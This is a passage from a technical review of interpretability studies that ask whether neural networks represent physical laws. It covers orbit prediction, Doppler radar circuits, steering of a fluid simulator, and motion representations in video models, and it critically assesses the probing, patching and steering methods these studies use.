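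The table is better evidence that the transformer's predictions follow no simple law than that it uses five laws, though the paper suggests it behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The samples are all drawn at random from one fine-tuned network's predictions, and symbolic regression returns a formula even when no simple one fits.

The comparison with the oracle is also not quite fair, because the oracle received the planet's mass, while the transformer had to infer it from two example forces per system. The sun's gravity accelerates a planet by $Gm_{\text{sun}}/r^2$, which doesn't depend on the planet's mass, so a planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same path whatever its mass. The force on the planet, however, is proportional to its mass.

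Missing information about the masses can't explain all the failures. In the solar-system test, the researchers scaled the forces so that the largest force on each planet was 1, which removed the masses from the target. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses can be inferred from the bodies' movements, and symbolic regression still returned the wrong formula, $m_1 e^{-r}$.

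### Changing the network changes what probes find

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause in the network's design. Vafa's network represents each bin by a list of numbers that starts out random, so nothing in the input indicates that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to these lists in the released network, and it predicted the coordinate with an R-squared of only 0.86. They argue that a network that represents coordinates this poorly can't calculate distances, and so can't calculate forces. This conclusion seems premature, because the network predicts positions very accurately. Precise positions must be available somewhere in its computation, even if a linear probe can't read them from the first layer.

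Liu and colleagues then trained their own transformers on a simpler problem, a single planet orbiting a fixed sun with $Gm_{\text{sun}} = 1$, and made three changes:

- They entered the coordinates as continuous numbers instead of bins.
- They added random noise to the past positions during training. Without it, small errors accumulated until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away.
- They varied the context length, the number of past positions the network could use.

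The last change affected which quantities linear probes could predict best. Some probes predicted the force, while others predicted the lengths of the ellipse's two half-axes and a vector that gives its orientation and elongation.

| Context length | R-squared for force | R-squared for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues called the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian, and found a gradual transition at context lengths in between. Networks with longer contexts also predicted orbits more accurately, so choosing the most accurate network would have meant choosing the one that represented force less precisely.

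They chose a context of two because Newton's law allows a local update. With a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$\mathbf{r}_{n+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_n - \mathbf{r}_{n-1} - \Delta t^2\,\frac{\mathbf{r}_n}{|\mathbf{r}_n|^3}$$

The last term is the effect of the force. A network could instead work out the ellipse and move the planet along it.

### Two correct descriptions of the same path

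The probe scores don't settle which of these procedures either network uses. Two recent positions give the planet's position $\mathbf{r}$ and approximately its velocity $\mathbf{v}$. From these, both the force per unit mass and the ellipse's longer half-axis $a$ follow:

$$\mathbf{F} = -\frac{\mathbf{r}}{|\mathbf{r}|^3}, \qquad \frac{1}{a} = \frac{2}{|\mathbf{r}|} - |\mathbf{v}|^2$$

So a network with a context of two has enough information to calculate the ellipse, and one with a context of 100 has enough to calculate the force. This may be why even the lower scores are around 0.9.

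The simple update also can't fully explain the "Newtonian" network. The smallest, most elongated orbits in the data pass within 0.1 units of the sun, where the force term is $0.2^2 \times 100 = 4$ units. The whole orbit is only 1 unit long, so a network that predicts these close passes well must do more than a single update.

Kantamneni and colleagues met the same problem with the harmonic oscillator. Probes recovered the intermediate quantities of all three candidate numerical methods, with R-squared values of up to 0.66, 0.67 and 0.84. When they constructed artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone, probes still recovered the other two methods' quantities about as well. Their case for the matrix exponential therefore depended on replacing activations, which worked best for that method. The evidence was much weaker for a damped oscillator.

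Physics has other equivalent descriptions too. Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, gave networks a choice of 172 mathematical terms for predicting motion. Networks trained on textbook problems tended towards one of two standard formulations of mechanics, the Hamiltonian or the Lagrangian. One network trained on a simple spring gave significant weight to 42 terms, although one would have been enough.

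Vafa and colleagues say in their appendix that they generated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at a given time. The orbits agree with Newton's law, but the program didn't need to calculate a force and use it to update the planet's motion at each step. Knowing that the output obeys a law therefore doesn't tell us which variables a network should contain.

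### Network, test or target

Vafa and colleagues' negative result has at least three possible explanations. The network may not organise orbits by their physical state, fine-tuning may have failed to reveal what the network had learned, or the researchers may have looked for the wrong variables.

If the network is responsible, changing how it learns should change the result of the same test. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of this in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. They trained similar transformers on 100,000 orbits, then fine-tuned them on 25 example forces per orbit. They scored the predicted force directions by cosine similarity, and the ordinary network averaged 0.337. A second network predicted movements relative to the star and also learned to predict how its own activations would change as a planet moved. It averaged 0.544 and did better than the ordinary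 network in 13 of 16 cases, although its original training had included no forces. The improvement is clear, but the result is still far from Newton's law and comes from one training run of each network. A third design predicted orbits more accurately than the second but was not as good at learning forces.

Checking the test requires a network known to calculate forces. The oracle shows that the examples contain enough information for a model that already has the state, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning would find a force variable inside a transformer. If a transformer built to compute forces also failed, the negative result would be weak evidence about the original network. The test's results also depend on its settings. On Othello, increasing the number of examples from 10 to 500 lowered the transformer's score for respecting state from 0.86 to 0.58 and raised its score for distinguishing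 state from 0.36 to 0.85.

Researchers could check the orbit probe's target by repeating the probe with Kepler's variables. The choice of variables matters for this probe because it uses linear functions of the state, whereas the scores in the five-position example depend only on whether two states are the same. A planet's position and velocity, together with the sun's mass, contain the same information as the planet's ellipse, its place on the ellipse and its orbital period, but a linear function of one set is generally not a linear function of the other. A network that organised orbits by their ellipses could therefore fail the published test and pass the new one. Liu and colleagues did not run either version on their networks.

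New inputs can distinguish between some of the procedures a network might use. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 suddenly speeds up by 10%, so that its new orbit reaches a maximum distance of 1.53. A network that uses only the latest positions should predict the new path almost at once, while one that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions should take longer to adjust. But this test would not distinguish a network that calculates the force from one that calculates a new ellipse from the latest two positions.

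Testing that distinction requires editing the activations. If a network uses the update rule, changing its represented force by $\delta\mathbf{F}$ should move the next predicted position by exactly $\Delta t^2\,\delta\mathbf{F}$, which researchers could check. Liu and colleagues used only probes, so they have no such evidence.

In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, Bao (2026) tried a related edit on networks trained to predict videos of a swinging pendulum. Bao searched the activations for a quantity that stays nearly constant during each swing, as energy does without friction. In three trained networks, the quantity found this way correlated with the true energy at 0.967 or higher. Correlations reached 0.908 in untrained networks, so the high correlation alone was weak evidence of learning. Networks trained on pendulums with friction were a better control,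 and the search found no comparable quantity in them.

When the frictionless networks predicted further ahead without new images, the energy-like quantity drifted. Bao pushed it back towards its starting value at each step, and the prediction error over 50 steps fell by 2.9% to 3.5%. Doing the same with random quantities usually made the predictions much worse. But in one of the three networks, some random quantities reduced the error more than the energy-like one did, and Bao doesn't know why.

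## Radar: testing a circuit against the Doppler law

The orbit studies used the law of gravity to judge a network's predictions and the quantities that probes read from it. Researchers can also test a circuit against a law by checking whether a subset of components is enough to produce the response that the law requires. *LAWFUL* (Chen, Parker and Arora, 2026) did this for a small transformer that predicts radar measurements of a walking person.

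A Doppler radar sends out microwaves and measures how much the frequency of their reflection has shifted. The shift, or Doppler frequency, is

$$f = \frac{2v}{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength and $v$ is the radial velocity, the speed directly towards or away from the radar. The factor of 2 is there because each metre the person moves changes the length of the round trip by two metres. With a wavelength of 5.18 centimetres, a radial velocity of 1 m/s gives a shift of about 39 Hz. Sideways motion gives almost none. Arms and legs move at different speeds from the torso, so the reflection contains a spread of frequencies, and a spectrum records the power at each one.

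Chen, Parker and Arora had introduced the network a year earlier in *MoCap2Radar* (2025). Cameras tracked 53 reflective markers on one man while a radar recorded him. The network takes one second of marker positions (256 frames) and predicts a spectrum with 256 frequencies. Its spatial part relates the markers within a frame, and its temporal part relates the frames to each other. The researchers trained it on straight walks across a room and tested it on a walk with arbitrary changes of speed and direction.

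The training data contain radial velocity and Doppler frequency only implicitly. Successive positions determine the velocity, and each entry of the spectrum corresponds to a fixed frequency. The network still has to learn how velocity and frequency are related.

### From marker positions to a consistency score

The network and the law have different inputs and outputs, so Chen and colleagues first translate both into common terms. On the input side, they calculate each marker's distance $r$ from the radar and estimate its radial velocity from the frames before and after:

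$$v_t \approx \frac{r_{t+1} - r_{t-1}}{2\Delta t}$$

On the output side, they reduce each predicted spectrum to its centroid, the average frequency weighted by power:

$$c = \frac{\sum_k P_k \nu_k}{\sum_k P_k}$$

Here $P_k$ is the power at frequency $\nu_k$. A spectrum with 3 units of power at 20 Hz and 1 unit at 60 Hz has a centroid of 30 Hz. The law's prediction is a weighted average of the Doppler formula's results for every marker, with more weight on parts of the body with more surface area.

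They then alter the walk by splitting each marker's movement between frames into a part along the radar's line of sight and a part across it, multiplying the first part by a factor $\alpha$, and rebuilding the path. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a step of 4 millimetres away from the radar and 3 millimetres sideways becomes 2 millimetres away and 3 sideways. A negative $\alpha$ reverses the motion along the line of sight.

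The network's response to each $\alpha$ is the slope that best relates the new centroids to the original ones over all windows $i$:

$$m(\alpha) = \frac{\sum_i c_i \, c_i^{(\alpha)}}{\sum_i c_i^2}$$

If every centroid halves, the slope is 0.5. The consistency score compares the network's slopes, $m_f$, with the law's, $m_g$:

$$M = 1 - \frac{\sum_\alpha \big(m_f(\alpha) - m_g(\alpha)\big)^2}{\sum_\alpha \big(m_g(\alpha) - \bar{m}_g\big)^2}$$

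A score of 1 means that the slopes match exactly. The whole network scored 0.988.

Under the Doppler law, scaling every radial velocity by $\alpha$ scales every frequency by $\alpha$, so $m_g(\alpha)$ is $\alpha$ whatever the wavelength or the weights for parts of the body. The crude weights therefore don't affect the score. But the score also can't test the constant $2/\lambda$. A network that predicted every frequency at half its correct value would still score 1, because the formula compares the network's altered predictions with its original ones.

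The score comes from *What Physics do Data-Driven MoCap-to-Radar Models Learn?* (Chen, Parker and Arora, 2026), an earlier study of several network designs. The study used values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1 and also measured the correlation between the predicted centroids and those calculated from the markers.

| Network | Average error in the spectrum | Correlation with calculated centroid | Consistency score |
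|---|---|---|---|
| The design later used in *LAWFUL* | 4.76 dB | 0.945 | 0.969 |
| A variant without temporal attention | 4.95 dB | 0.302 | −1.116 |
| A simple network with one hidden layer | 8.03 dB | 0.010 | 0.654 |

The first two networks have nearly the same error, but only the first responds to velocity as the law requires. The third scores fairly well on consistency although its centroids are unrelated to the correct ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that it behaves almost like a linear function, so scaling the movement scales whatever it predicts. They describe the two physical measures as necessary but not sufficient for physical consistency.

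### Sufficiency and necessity

The network has 18 components that the researchers can patch: eight attention heads and one feed-forward block (MLP) in the spatial part, and the same in the temporal part. An attention head combines information from different markers or frames, and an MLP then processes the result. For a candidate circuit $C$, Chen and colleagues run the network on the original walk and on the altered walk, then mix the activations in two ways:

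- In the sufficiency test, the components in $C$ get their activations from the altered walk and all others keep those from the original. If $C$ is sufficient, the output responds as if the whole network had received the altered walk.
- In the necessity test, the components in $C$ keep their original activations and all others get those from the altered walk. If $C$ is necessary, the proper response disappears.

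They report how far each patched score falls below the score of the whole network, $M_0 = 0.988$:

$$\Delta_{\text{suf}} = M_0 - M_{\text{suf}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{nec}} = M_0 - M_{\text{nec}}$$

A good circuit has a small sufficiency gap and a large necessity gap.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses logic gates to explain why the two tests can disagree. If a behaviour needs both components A and B (an AND gate), restoring A alone does not bring it back, but disrupting A alone breaks it. If either component is enough (an OR gate), restoring A brings the behaviour back, but disrupting A changes nothing because B still produces it.

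Chen and colleagues built their circuits by repeatedly adding the component that most reduced the sufficiency gap, then removing any recent additions that had become redundant. As a control, they repeated each test with activations from an altered walk at a different, randomly chosen moment.

| Components in the circuit | Sufficiency gap | Control | Necessity gap | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
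| 3 | 0.49 | 1.82 | 1.89 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 2.11 | 2.43 | 1.29 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 2.39 | 3.08 | 2.17 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 2.52 | 3.19 | 2.03 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 3.05 | 3.50 | 3.23 |

The smallest circuit contains the temporal MLP and two temporal heads, h6 and h7. The largest contains seven temporal components and two spatial ones, and keeps 91% of the whole network's score. Because the formula squares the errors, this doesn't mean that the circuit transmits 91% of the response. If the values of $\alpha$ are evenly spread over the tested range, from −1.16 to 1.16, a circuit that produced only 82% of every required change would get the same score.

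The same assumption gives a reference point for interpreting the necessity gaps. An output that ignores $\alpha$ has a slope of 1 throughout. The average of $(1-\alpha)^2$ over the range is about 1.45 and the average of $\alpha^2$ is about 0.45, so the score is $1 - 1.45/0.45$, or about −2.2. A gap of about 3.2 therefore means the output does not respond to $\alpha$. The nine components outside the largest circuit have a gap of 3.50, which is slightly worse than no response.

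The control for the largest circuit has a gap of 3.23, almost exactly the no-response value. So when the researchers perturb only the nine outside components, it makes little difference whether the new activations come from the right moment. We would expect this if those components have little influence on the centroid, but it means the control adds almost no information. For the three-component circuit, the difference between 1.89 and 1.11 is larger but ambiguous. An output unrelated to the original has a slope near 0 and a gap of about 1, so activations from the wrong moment could lower the gap just by scrambling the output.

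The sufficiency control is much more informative. The largest circuit has a gap of 0.09 with activations from the right moment and 3.05 with activations from the wrong moment. This rules out the possibility that any altered activations in those nine places would work, but it doesn't show that these nine components work better than another nine would. The paper does report one comparison with another nine, because the necessity test of the circuit is also the sufficiency test of the nine components left out, and they fail badly. But the search had already taken the best components, so this is a weak comparison.

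The official threshold for necessity was also lenient. It required a gap of at least 0.89 for the largest circuit. By the same calculation, the circuit would have passed even if the components outside it transmitted nearly half of the proper response. The measured gap was far larger, so the leniency doesn't matter here, but it could for another network. Chen and colleagues also didn't use necessity in the search and calculated it only afterwards.

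Results from simulated systems support giving that test more weight. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tried more than thirty ways of scoring explanations on ten systems with known correct explanations. Only causal scores reliably distinguished valid explanations from invalid ones, and only when they also tested the parts that the explanation left out.

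Eighteen components have 262,144 possible subsets, and the search examined a tiny fraction of them. Several different circuits might pass, as they did in the XOR networks that Méloux and colleagues searched exhaustively. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls this circuit non-uniqueness and measures it by the share of connections that two successful circuits have in common. The Doppler law specifies only a response, so researchers can't use it to determine which circuit is right. To test that, they need networks whose circuits they know in advance.

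### Faster, backwards and sideways

A circuit found on ordinary walks might work only for them, so Chen and colleagues worked out the range of velocities over which the law should hold for this network. They set the limit at $\alpha = 2.6/2.24$, or about 1.16 in either direction, because the radar can resolve radial velocities up to 2.6 m/s and the fastest body-level velocity in the training data was 2.24 m/s.

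Within this range, the network's slopes followed the law closely. The nine-component circuit was most accurate between 0 and 1 and deviated from the law earlier for negative values. Chen and colleagues suggest that other components may help reverse the sign.

The network also makes errors in individual frames that its high score for reversed motion doesn't show. In the earlier study, networks of this design predicted the sign reversal correctly in only 69.5% of frames on average, where chance is 50%. The slope can still be nearly right because large centroids contribute most to the sums, and many of the errors may occur where the centroid is close to zero.

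When Chen and colleagues extended the range of $\alpha$ to −2 and 2, both the network and the circuit departed from the law. The Doppler formula still holds at these speeds, but the radar can't measure them and the training data doesn't contain them. They could not tell which limit was responsible. Scoring slow and fast moments separately might help. A person moving at 1 m/s reaches only 2 m/s when $\alpha$ is 2, which is within both limits, so a failure there would need another explanation.

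The law also requires that some changes have no effect, which the researchers tested by removing all radial motion and scaling the sideways motion instead. The responses of the network, the circuit and the remaining components were all small. For the remaining components, this is weak evidence of lawful behavior, because components that respond to nothing also produce a flat line. The level of the line is more informative, because at $\alpha = 0$ the body is stationary and the Doppler response should vanish. It did for the whole network, but the circuit was slightly off and the remaining components were far off.

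### Where velocity appears

To find out what the components represent, Chen and colleagues trained linear probes to predict each marker's radial velocity from the activations.

| Activations given to the probe | R-squared |
|---|---|
| Input to the temporal part | 0.019 |
| Best single attention head in the circuit | 0.213 |
| All attention heads in the circuit together | 0.761 |
| Temporal MLP | 0.556 |
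| Temporal MLP, with the attention output replaced by its average | 0.0004 |
| The nine components outside the circuit | 0.347 |

They conclude that radial velocity emerges from the combined output of the heads and then passes through the temporal MLP. The collapse to 0.0004 is good evidence for the second claim, since it shows that the MLP depends on attention for this information. The jump from 0.213 to 0.761 is harder to interpret. A single temporal head gives the probe 32 numbers, and the combined heads give it several times as many, so the probe itself may do some of the combining. Subtracting an early position from a late one is a linear operation, which a linear probe can learn even if the network doesn't perform it.

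A probe also recovers a fair amount of velocity information from the nine components outside the circuit, but perturbing them does not change the centroid properly.

Patching can mislead in a related way because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, a late component's stored activations already reflect everything that happened before it. The temporal MLP has by far the smallest sufficiency gap of any component patched alone, 1.295, but its stored activations include what the heads computed from the altered walk. We therefore can't use the gap to measure how much of the velocity calculation takes place in the MLP.

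### Adaptive time differences

An attention head computes a weighted average of its values, which are the information it takes from each frame. Its attention pattern sets each frame's weight. Chen and colleagues patched the patterns and values separately in all the circuit's heads. Replacing only the patterns left a sufficiency gap of 0.35, compared with 1.31 for replacing only the values. Patching patterns also worked better than patching values for five of the six temporal heads.

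The paper says that the patterns, rather than the values, carry the response to velocity, which overstates the contrast. With no response, the gap would be about 3.2, so a gap of 1.31 still leaves a substantial role for the values. If the shortfall was the same at every $\alpha$, the patterns alone produced about two-thirds of the required change and the values alone about a third.

Chen and colleagues infer from the role of the patterns that the network computes adaptive time differences. It would estimate velocity by comparing positions in two frames, using a short interval for fast motion and a longer one for slow motion. The average attention maps are consistent with such a comparison. Head h6 attends mostly to the earliest frames of the window and h7 to the latest, which could supply the two positions. However, each map averages over 200 windows, so it can't show whether the interval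 changes with speed.

The patching result is also hard to reconcile with this explanation. Suppose a person walks away from the radar at 1 m/s, and the network compares positions 0.2 seconds apart. At half the speed, it switches to an interval of 0.4 seconds. Patching only the slow walk's attention pattern into the original run would make the network compare the original positions over 0.4 seconds. It would find a movement of 0.4 metres and, after dividing by the interval, still calculate 1 m/s. If it doesn't divide by the interval, its prediction would double with the movement. The law requires the prediction to halve, which happens in neither case, yet patching the patterns did reproduce most of the lawful response. Attention weights that themselves vary with speed would explain this better than a choice of interval.

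The Doppler law can't distinguish between these accounts, but researchers could at least plot the interval between the most attended frames against $\alpha$. They could also test whether the network uses an internal velocity at all by adding a chosen $\delta v$ to the velocity that the probe reads for every marker and checking whether the centroid moves by $2\,\delta v/\lambda$. This would also test the law's constant, which the consistency score doesn't test.

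Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one linear law on one network with only 3.2 million parameters. The linearity matters because even the simple network with unrelated centroids scored 0.654, and a nonlinear law such as gravity would be harder to satisfy by accident. Their method takes the law as given, so it can't be used to choose between rival descriptions like those of an orbit. They scaled the whole body's motion by the same factor and did not try changing only an arm or a leg. The centroid would be a poor measure of such a change because it reduces the spectrum to one number. The components that predict the limbs' separate traces may also not be the nine they found.

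## Fluid simulators and video models: finding and steering physical quantities

Walrus is a transformer much larger than the radar network, which learned from one man's walks. Walrus learned from The Well, a 15-terabyte collection of simulations of fluids, supernovae, sound waves, chemical reactions and other systems. It receives successive snapshots of a system as grids of values, such as pressure and velocity, and predicts how those values will change by the next snapshot. Because one network handles all these systems, researchers can test whether it represents something as general as rotation, and whether they can increase or decrease it.

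In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) tried this with steering vectors. They began with shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other at different speeds and either stay smooth or roll up into vortices. They sorted 28 parameter settings into 18 with vortices and 10 without. They then recorded the activations after the last transformer block, just before the decoder that turns activations back into a grid. As is common for steering vectors, they subtracted the average for the smooth flows from the average for the swirling ones, but separately for each position in space and time, which gives a steering tensor $\Delta$. During prediction, they added this tensor to the activations $a$ at every time step and rescaled the result to the original length of $a$:

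$$a' = a + \alpha\,\|a\|^2\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|^2}$$

The size of the push relative to the activations is $\alpha\|a\|/\|\Delta\|$, so the same $\alpha$ can produce a stronger push in one simulation than in another. The paper has no calibration curve like the ones for traffic forecasts.

Subtracting the tensor from a flow with two large vortices removed them, more completely as the strength rose from 0.3 to 1. Fear and colleagues recognised that suppressing all change could also have this effect, because Walrus predicts changes and the flow starts smooth. Adding the tensor to a smooth flow is a harder test, and it produced slight disturbances at low strengths and well-formed vortices at about 0.4 to 0.5.

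However, the tensor contains a separate vector for every position, so it could hold the spatial pattern of the average vortex in its usual place, which the decoder reproduces in the output. This would explain why subtracting the tensor from another smooth flow inverted the pressure field, when less rotation should have flattened it. The inversion disappeared when $\Delta$ was averaged over all positions, which leaves a single vector with no spatial pattern. The averaged vector is better evidence of a general concept of rotation, but it produced a smaller, less well-formed vortex, even at a strength of 0.7 instead of 0.2.

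Fear and colleagues built two more tensors in the same way. The first came from simulations in which a dye spreads at different rates. Adding it blurred the boundary between the layers, and subtracting it sharpened the boundary. The second came from identical flows sampled at different frame rates, and adding it made a vortex form sooner.

Averaged vectors from shear flow also changed other systems. In a fluid heated from below, adding the rotation vector made convection start earlier and grow larger. In a simulation of two gases, it produced more swirls along the shock fronts, where real vortices would be expected, and the speed vector made the fronts move faster. Even in a chemical reaction with no fluid flow, small moving spots turned into spirals. Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus may have an abstract representation of rotation. But they don't report what random vectors of the same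 size do, and the reaction naturally forms spirals at other settings, so other disturbances might have the same effect.

### Valid physics or a cosmetic change

The researchers judged all of these results by eye from images, and they had chosen rotation partly because it is easy to see. They leave open whether Walrus starts a vortex with a physically valid disturbance and then simulates it correctly, whether it simulates a modified but self-consistent physics, or whether steering only makes the output look more like a vortex. They note, though, that the changes appear in all the fields together and in physically expected places.

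Their diffusion result offers a partial answer. The two simulations behind that tensor have the same viscosity, but the dye spreads 50 times faster in one. A dye used as a tracer normally has no effect on the flow that carries it. Its concentration $s$ follows

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial t} + \mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla s = D\,\nabla^2 s$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ is the velocity and $D$ sets how fast the dye spreads. The equations for velocity and pressure contain neither $s$ nor $D$, so changing $D$ should leave both fields exactly as they were. Adding the diffusion tensor instead enlarged the low-pressure regions and smoothed the horizontal velocity, much as a higher viscosity would. Fear and colleagues count the smoother gradients as an encouraging sign, but if the dye is a passive tracer, they are errors.

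Conserved quantities and related laws would give a numerical test for the vortices. Let $\omega = \partial u_y/\partial x - \partial u_x/\partial y$ be the vorticity, which measures local rotation. The table applies to a two-dimensional incompressible flow with viscosity $\nu$, periodic boundaries and no external forcing.

| Quantity | What a valid flow requires |
|---|---|
| Net outflow from any small region, $\nabla\cdot\mathbf{u}$ | Zero everywhere |
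| Total amount of dye | Constant |
| Enstrophy, $Z = \tfrac{1}{2}\int \omega^2$ | Never rises |
| Kinetic energy, $E = \tfrac{1}{2}\int \mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{u}$ | Falls at the rate $2\nu Z$ |

The enstrophy requirement is the most useful here. A smooth shear layer contains vorticity, and a real vortex forms when the flow concentrates it. If steering creates vortices by raising the enstrophy, it is adding vorticity, which violates the equations. Unsteered predictions contain errors too, so researchers would need to measure the same quantities with and without steering.

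To help separate the three explanations, researchers could steer Walrus for a few steps, stop, and start the numerical simulator from the resulting grid. If Walrus had introduced a valid disturbance, its later, unsteered predictions should match the simulator's. If it was simulating modified physics, a single altered viscosity should fit all the steered frames. The speed tensor is even easier to check, because a flow running 20% faster should look the same at frame 50 as the unsteered flow does at frame 60.

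Random vectors would be an important control in all of these tests. Fear and colleagues found that a flow close to forming vortices needed only a small push to form them, while a flow far from forming them needed such a large push that the pressure and vertical velocity became completely unphysical. A shear layer that is about to roll up may do so after almost any small disturbance, so a random vector might reproduce the most natural-looking results.

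In *Sparse Probes, Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald report less tidy results for the same model. They trained an SAE on one layer of Walrus, obtained more than 20,000 features, and used enstrophy to choose which ones to examine. Some features played similar roles in several shear flows, but only intermittently, and they didn't correspond cleanly to the components physicists usually divide a flow into. Compared with the numerical simulation, Walrus made some structures too diffuse and others too concentrated. The researchers could connect some of these errors to changes in which features were active.

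This is compatible with the steering results. Subtracting two averages always gives a vector, even if the network represents vortices differently between runs, because averaging hides the variation. The SAE may also have split a simple representation into many pieces, as SAEs can do even on synthetic data with known features. Steering with each feature that recurs across flows and measuring the resulting enstrophy would connect the two studies.

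### Motion in video encoders

A fluid simulator receives velocity directly as a grid of numbers, but a video model has to infer motion from pixels. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) examines the encoders of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, the parts that turn a video into activations. Both models learn by predicting hidden parts of videos. The researchers rendered videos of a single ball with a simulator, so they knew the ball's exact speed and direction.

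Probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but could read its direction only from about a third of the way through the network. At the same depth, probes began to distinguish physically possible videos from impossible ones, such as those in which an object vanishes. The two abilities seem to share a computation. When the researchers suppressed attention between nearby patches and frames in those layers, the R-squared for the ball's direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14 and accuracy on impossible videos fell from 78.3% to 61.7%. Accuracy at classifying still images hardly changed. However, the probes for the two tasks used nearly perpendicular directions in the activations.

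To count the dimensions that carry the direction of motion, Joseph and colleagues trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until the probes performed at chance, which took about 40 to 50 rounds. They then tried to change the represented motion to a chosen angle. Steering along one probe direction left an average error of more than 80 degrees, barely better than the 90 degrees expected from random angles. Steering along all the probe directions together reduced the error to less than 0.5 degrees.

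Steering along one direction failed, which is informative, but the success of steering along all of them is weaker evidence than it looks. An encoder doesn't generate video, so the researchers measured the result with a readout of the activations. Moving the activations along the directions that a readout depends on changes its output whether or not the network uses those directions, as with the probe for a robot arm's lift.

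*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) has a purer form of this problem, because it tests steering with the same probe that supplied the steering vector. Alam trained a probe on a smaller VideoMAE to separate possible from impossible videos, reached 70.1% accuracy at layer 5, and used the probe's weights as the steering vector. The probe then classified all 72 test videos as impossible at a steering strength of 5, and all of them as possible at −5. A large enough push along the probe's weights was bound to move every video across its decision boundary, even if the probe had been trained on meaningless labels.

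Alam also added the vector at other layers, which changed the classification at layers 0 to 5 but never at layers 6 to 11. Alam concludes that the relevant representation is localised at layer 5 and earlier. But the probe reads layer 5, which the network computes before layers 6 to 11, so edits at those layers can't affect the classification. The edits at layers 0 to 4 are more interesting because their effect had to pass through the network to reach the probe, although interpreting them would require a comparison with random vectors. The probe was also almost as accurate at layer 0 (69.8%), which is hard to reconcile with physical plausibility emerging partway through the network.

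### Changing the motion in a generated video

With models that generate video, researchers can check the effects of steering in the output. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) studied three diffusion models, which produce a video by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. They rendered 200 videos each of a rolling ball, colliding balls and a ball in flight, with exact labels for quantities such as speed and gravity. They added noise to these videos, passed them through the models and trained linear probes on the activations.

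The noisy video already contains some physical information, so the baseline is the same kind of probe trained on the models' input. The table gives R-squared values when signal and noise were equally strong.

| Model | Speed, activations | Speed, input | Gravity, activations | Gravity, input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| CogVideoX-1.5 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
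| Open-Sora 2.0 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.30 |

Comparison with the baseline shows that the models made gravity much easier to read, while most of the speed information was already in the input. Without that comparison, speed would look like the better result. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored at chance, so the probing method doesn't produce high scores by itself. The information was concentrated around the ball. When the researchers averaged the activations over the whole frame, the R-squared for gravity was at most 0.23.

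When Kneifl and colleagues changed the background, the camera angle, or the shape or number of objects, the probes still mostly ranked the videos in the right order, but their predictions had the wrong scale. The median correlation was 0.896, while the median R-squared fell to 0.16. After the researchers refitted just the scale and offset on ten new videos, the median R-squared was 0.876 for Wan and 0.905 for CogVideoX, but 0.295 for Open-Sora.

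The steering experiment used videos in which the ball rolled left. Pushing the activations towards "right" during the early, noisiest steps reversed the ball's motion more often than adding a written instruction that the ball should roll right. The written instruction worked in 30% of videos for Wan, 1.7% for CogVideoX and 4% for Open-Sora. Pushing the activations towards "left" did not reverse the motion in any video.

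The leftward control shows that the sign of the vector matters. It does less to rule out a general disturbance, because the ball was already moving left. A random vector, or one for upward motion, would be a better test. The steering also used a separate vector for each position in the video, so it might place the ball further to the right instead of changing a general representation of direction, as with Walrus. Steering failed when Kneifl and colleagues added the same vector at every position. They also could not steer any quantity except left or right motion.

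### Comparing with what would have happened

Checking an edit is harder in continuous physics than in a board game. A researcher can write down any Othello position, and the rules give the legal moves. A physical state includes exact positions, velocities and contacts, and a tiny difference before a collision can greatly change what happens afterward. To isolate the effect of one change, the researcher therefore needs to start both runs from exactly the same state and change only one thing.

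*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Interphyre, an environment of two-dimensional puzzles in which the player places a red ball so that the resulting collisions achieve a goal. A researcher can run a puzzle until a chosen event, such as two objects touching, and save the complete state, including how long each contact has lasted. The researcher can then restore that state twice, once unchanged and once with an object removed or a velocity altered, to get two runs that are identical up to that event.

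In their catapult puzzle, a green ball has to land in a basket. In one solution it bounces off a black ball on the way, and in another it flies straight in. Removing the black ball while the green ball is in flight makes the first attempt fail but doesn't affect the second. If a dataset mixes the two kinds of solution, there is no consistent answer for a probe to learn about whether the black ball matters.

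In a preliminary study, probes on the language model Qwen3-8B predicted the outcomes of such changes better than chance in three puzzles, but only when Chandra and colleagues accounted for the type of solution. As with the mostly predictable chessboard, the score should be compared with that of a simple guess, which here is the most common outcome within each type.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, apply the same kind of comparison to steering. They trained a small recurrent network, with a state of 192 numbers, to predict the motion of two colliding discs. They edited this state once to represent a chosen change in one disc's velocity, then let the network predict 12 more steps without further help. They compared its predictions with the simulator's output for a disc that had the new velocity. The Walrus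 vortices need a similar test.

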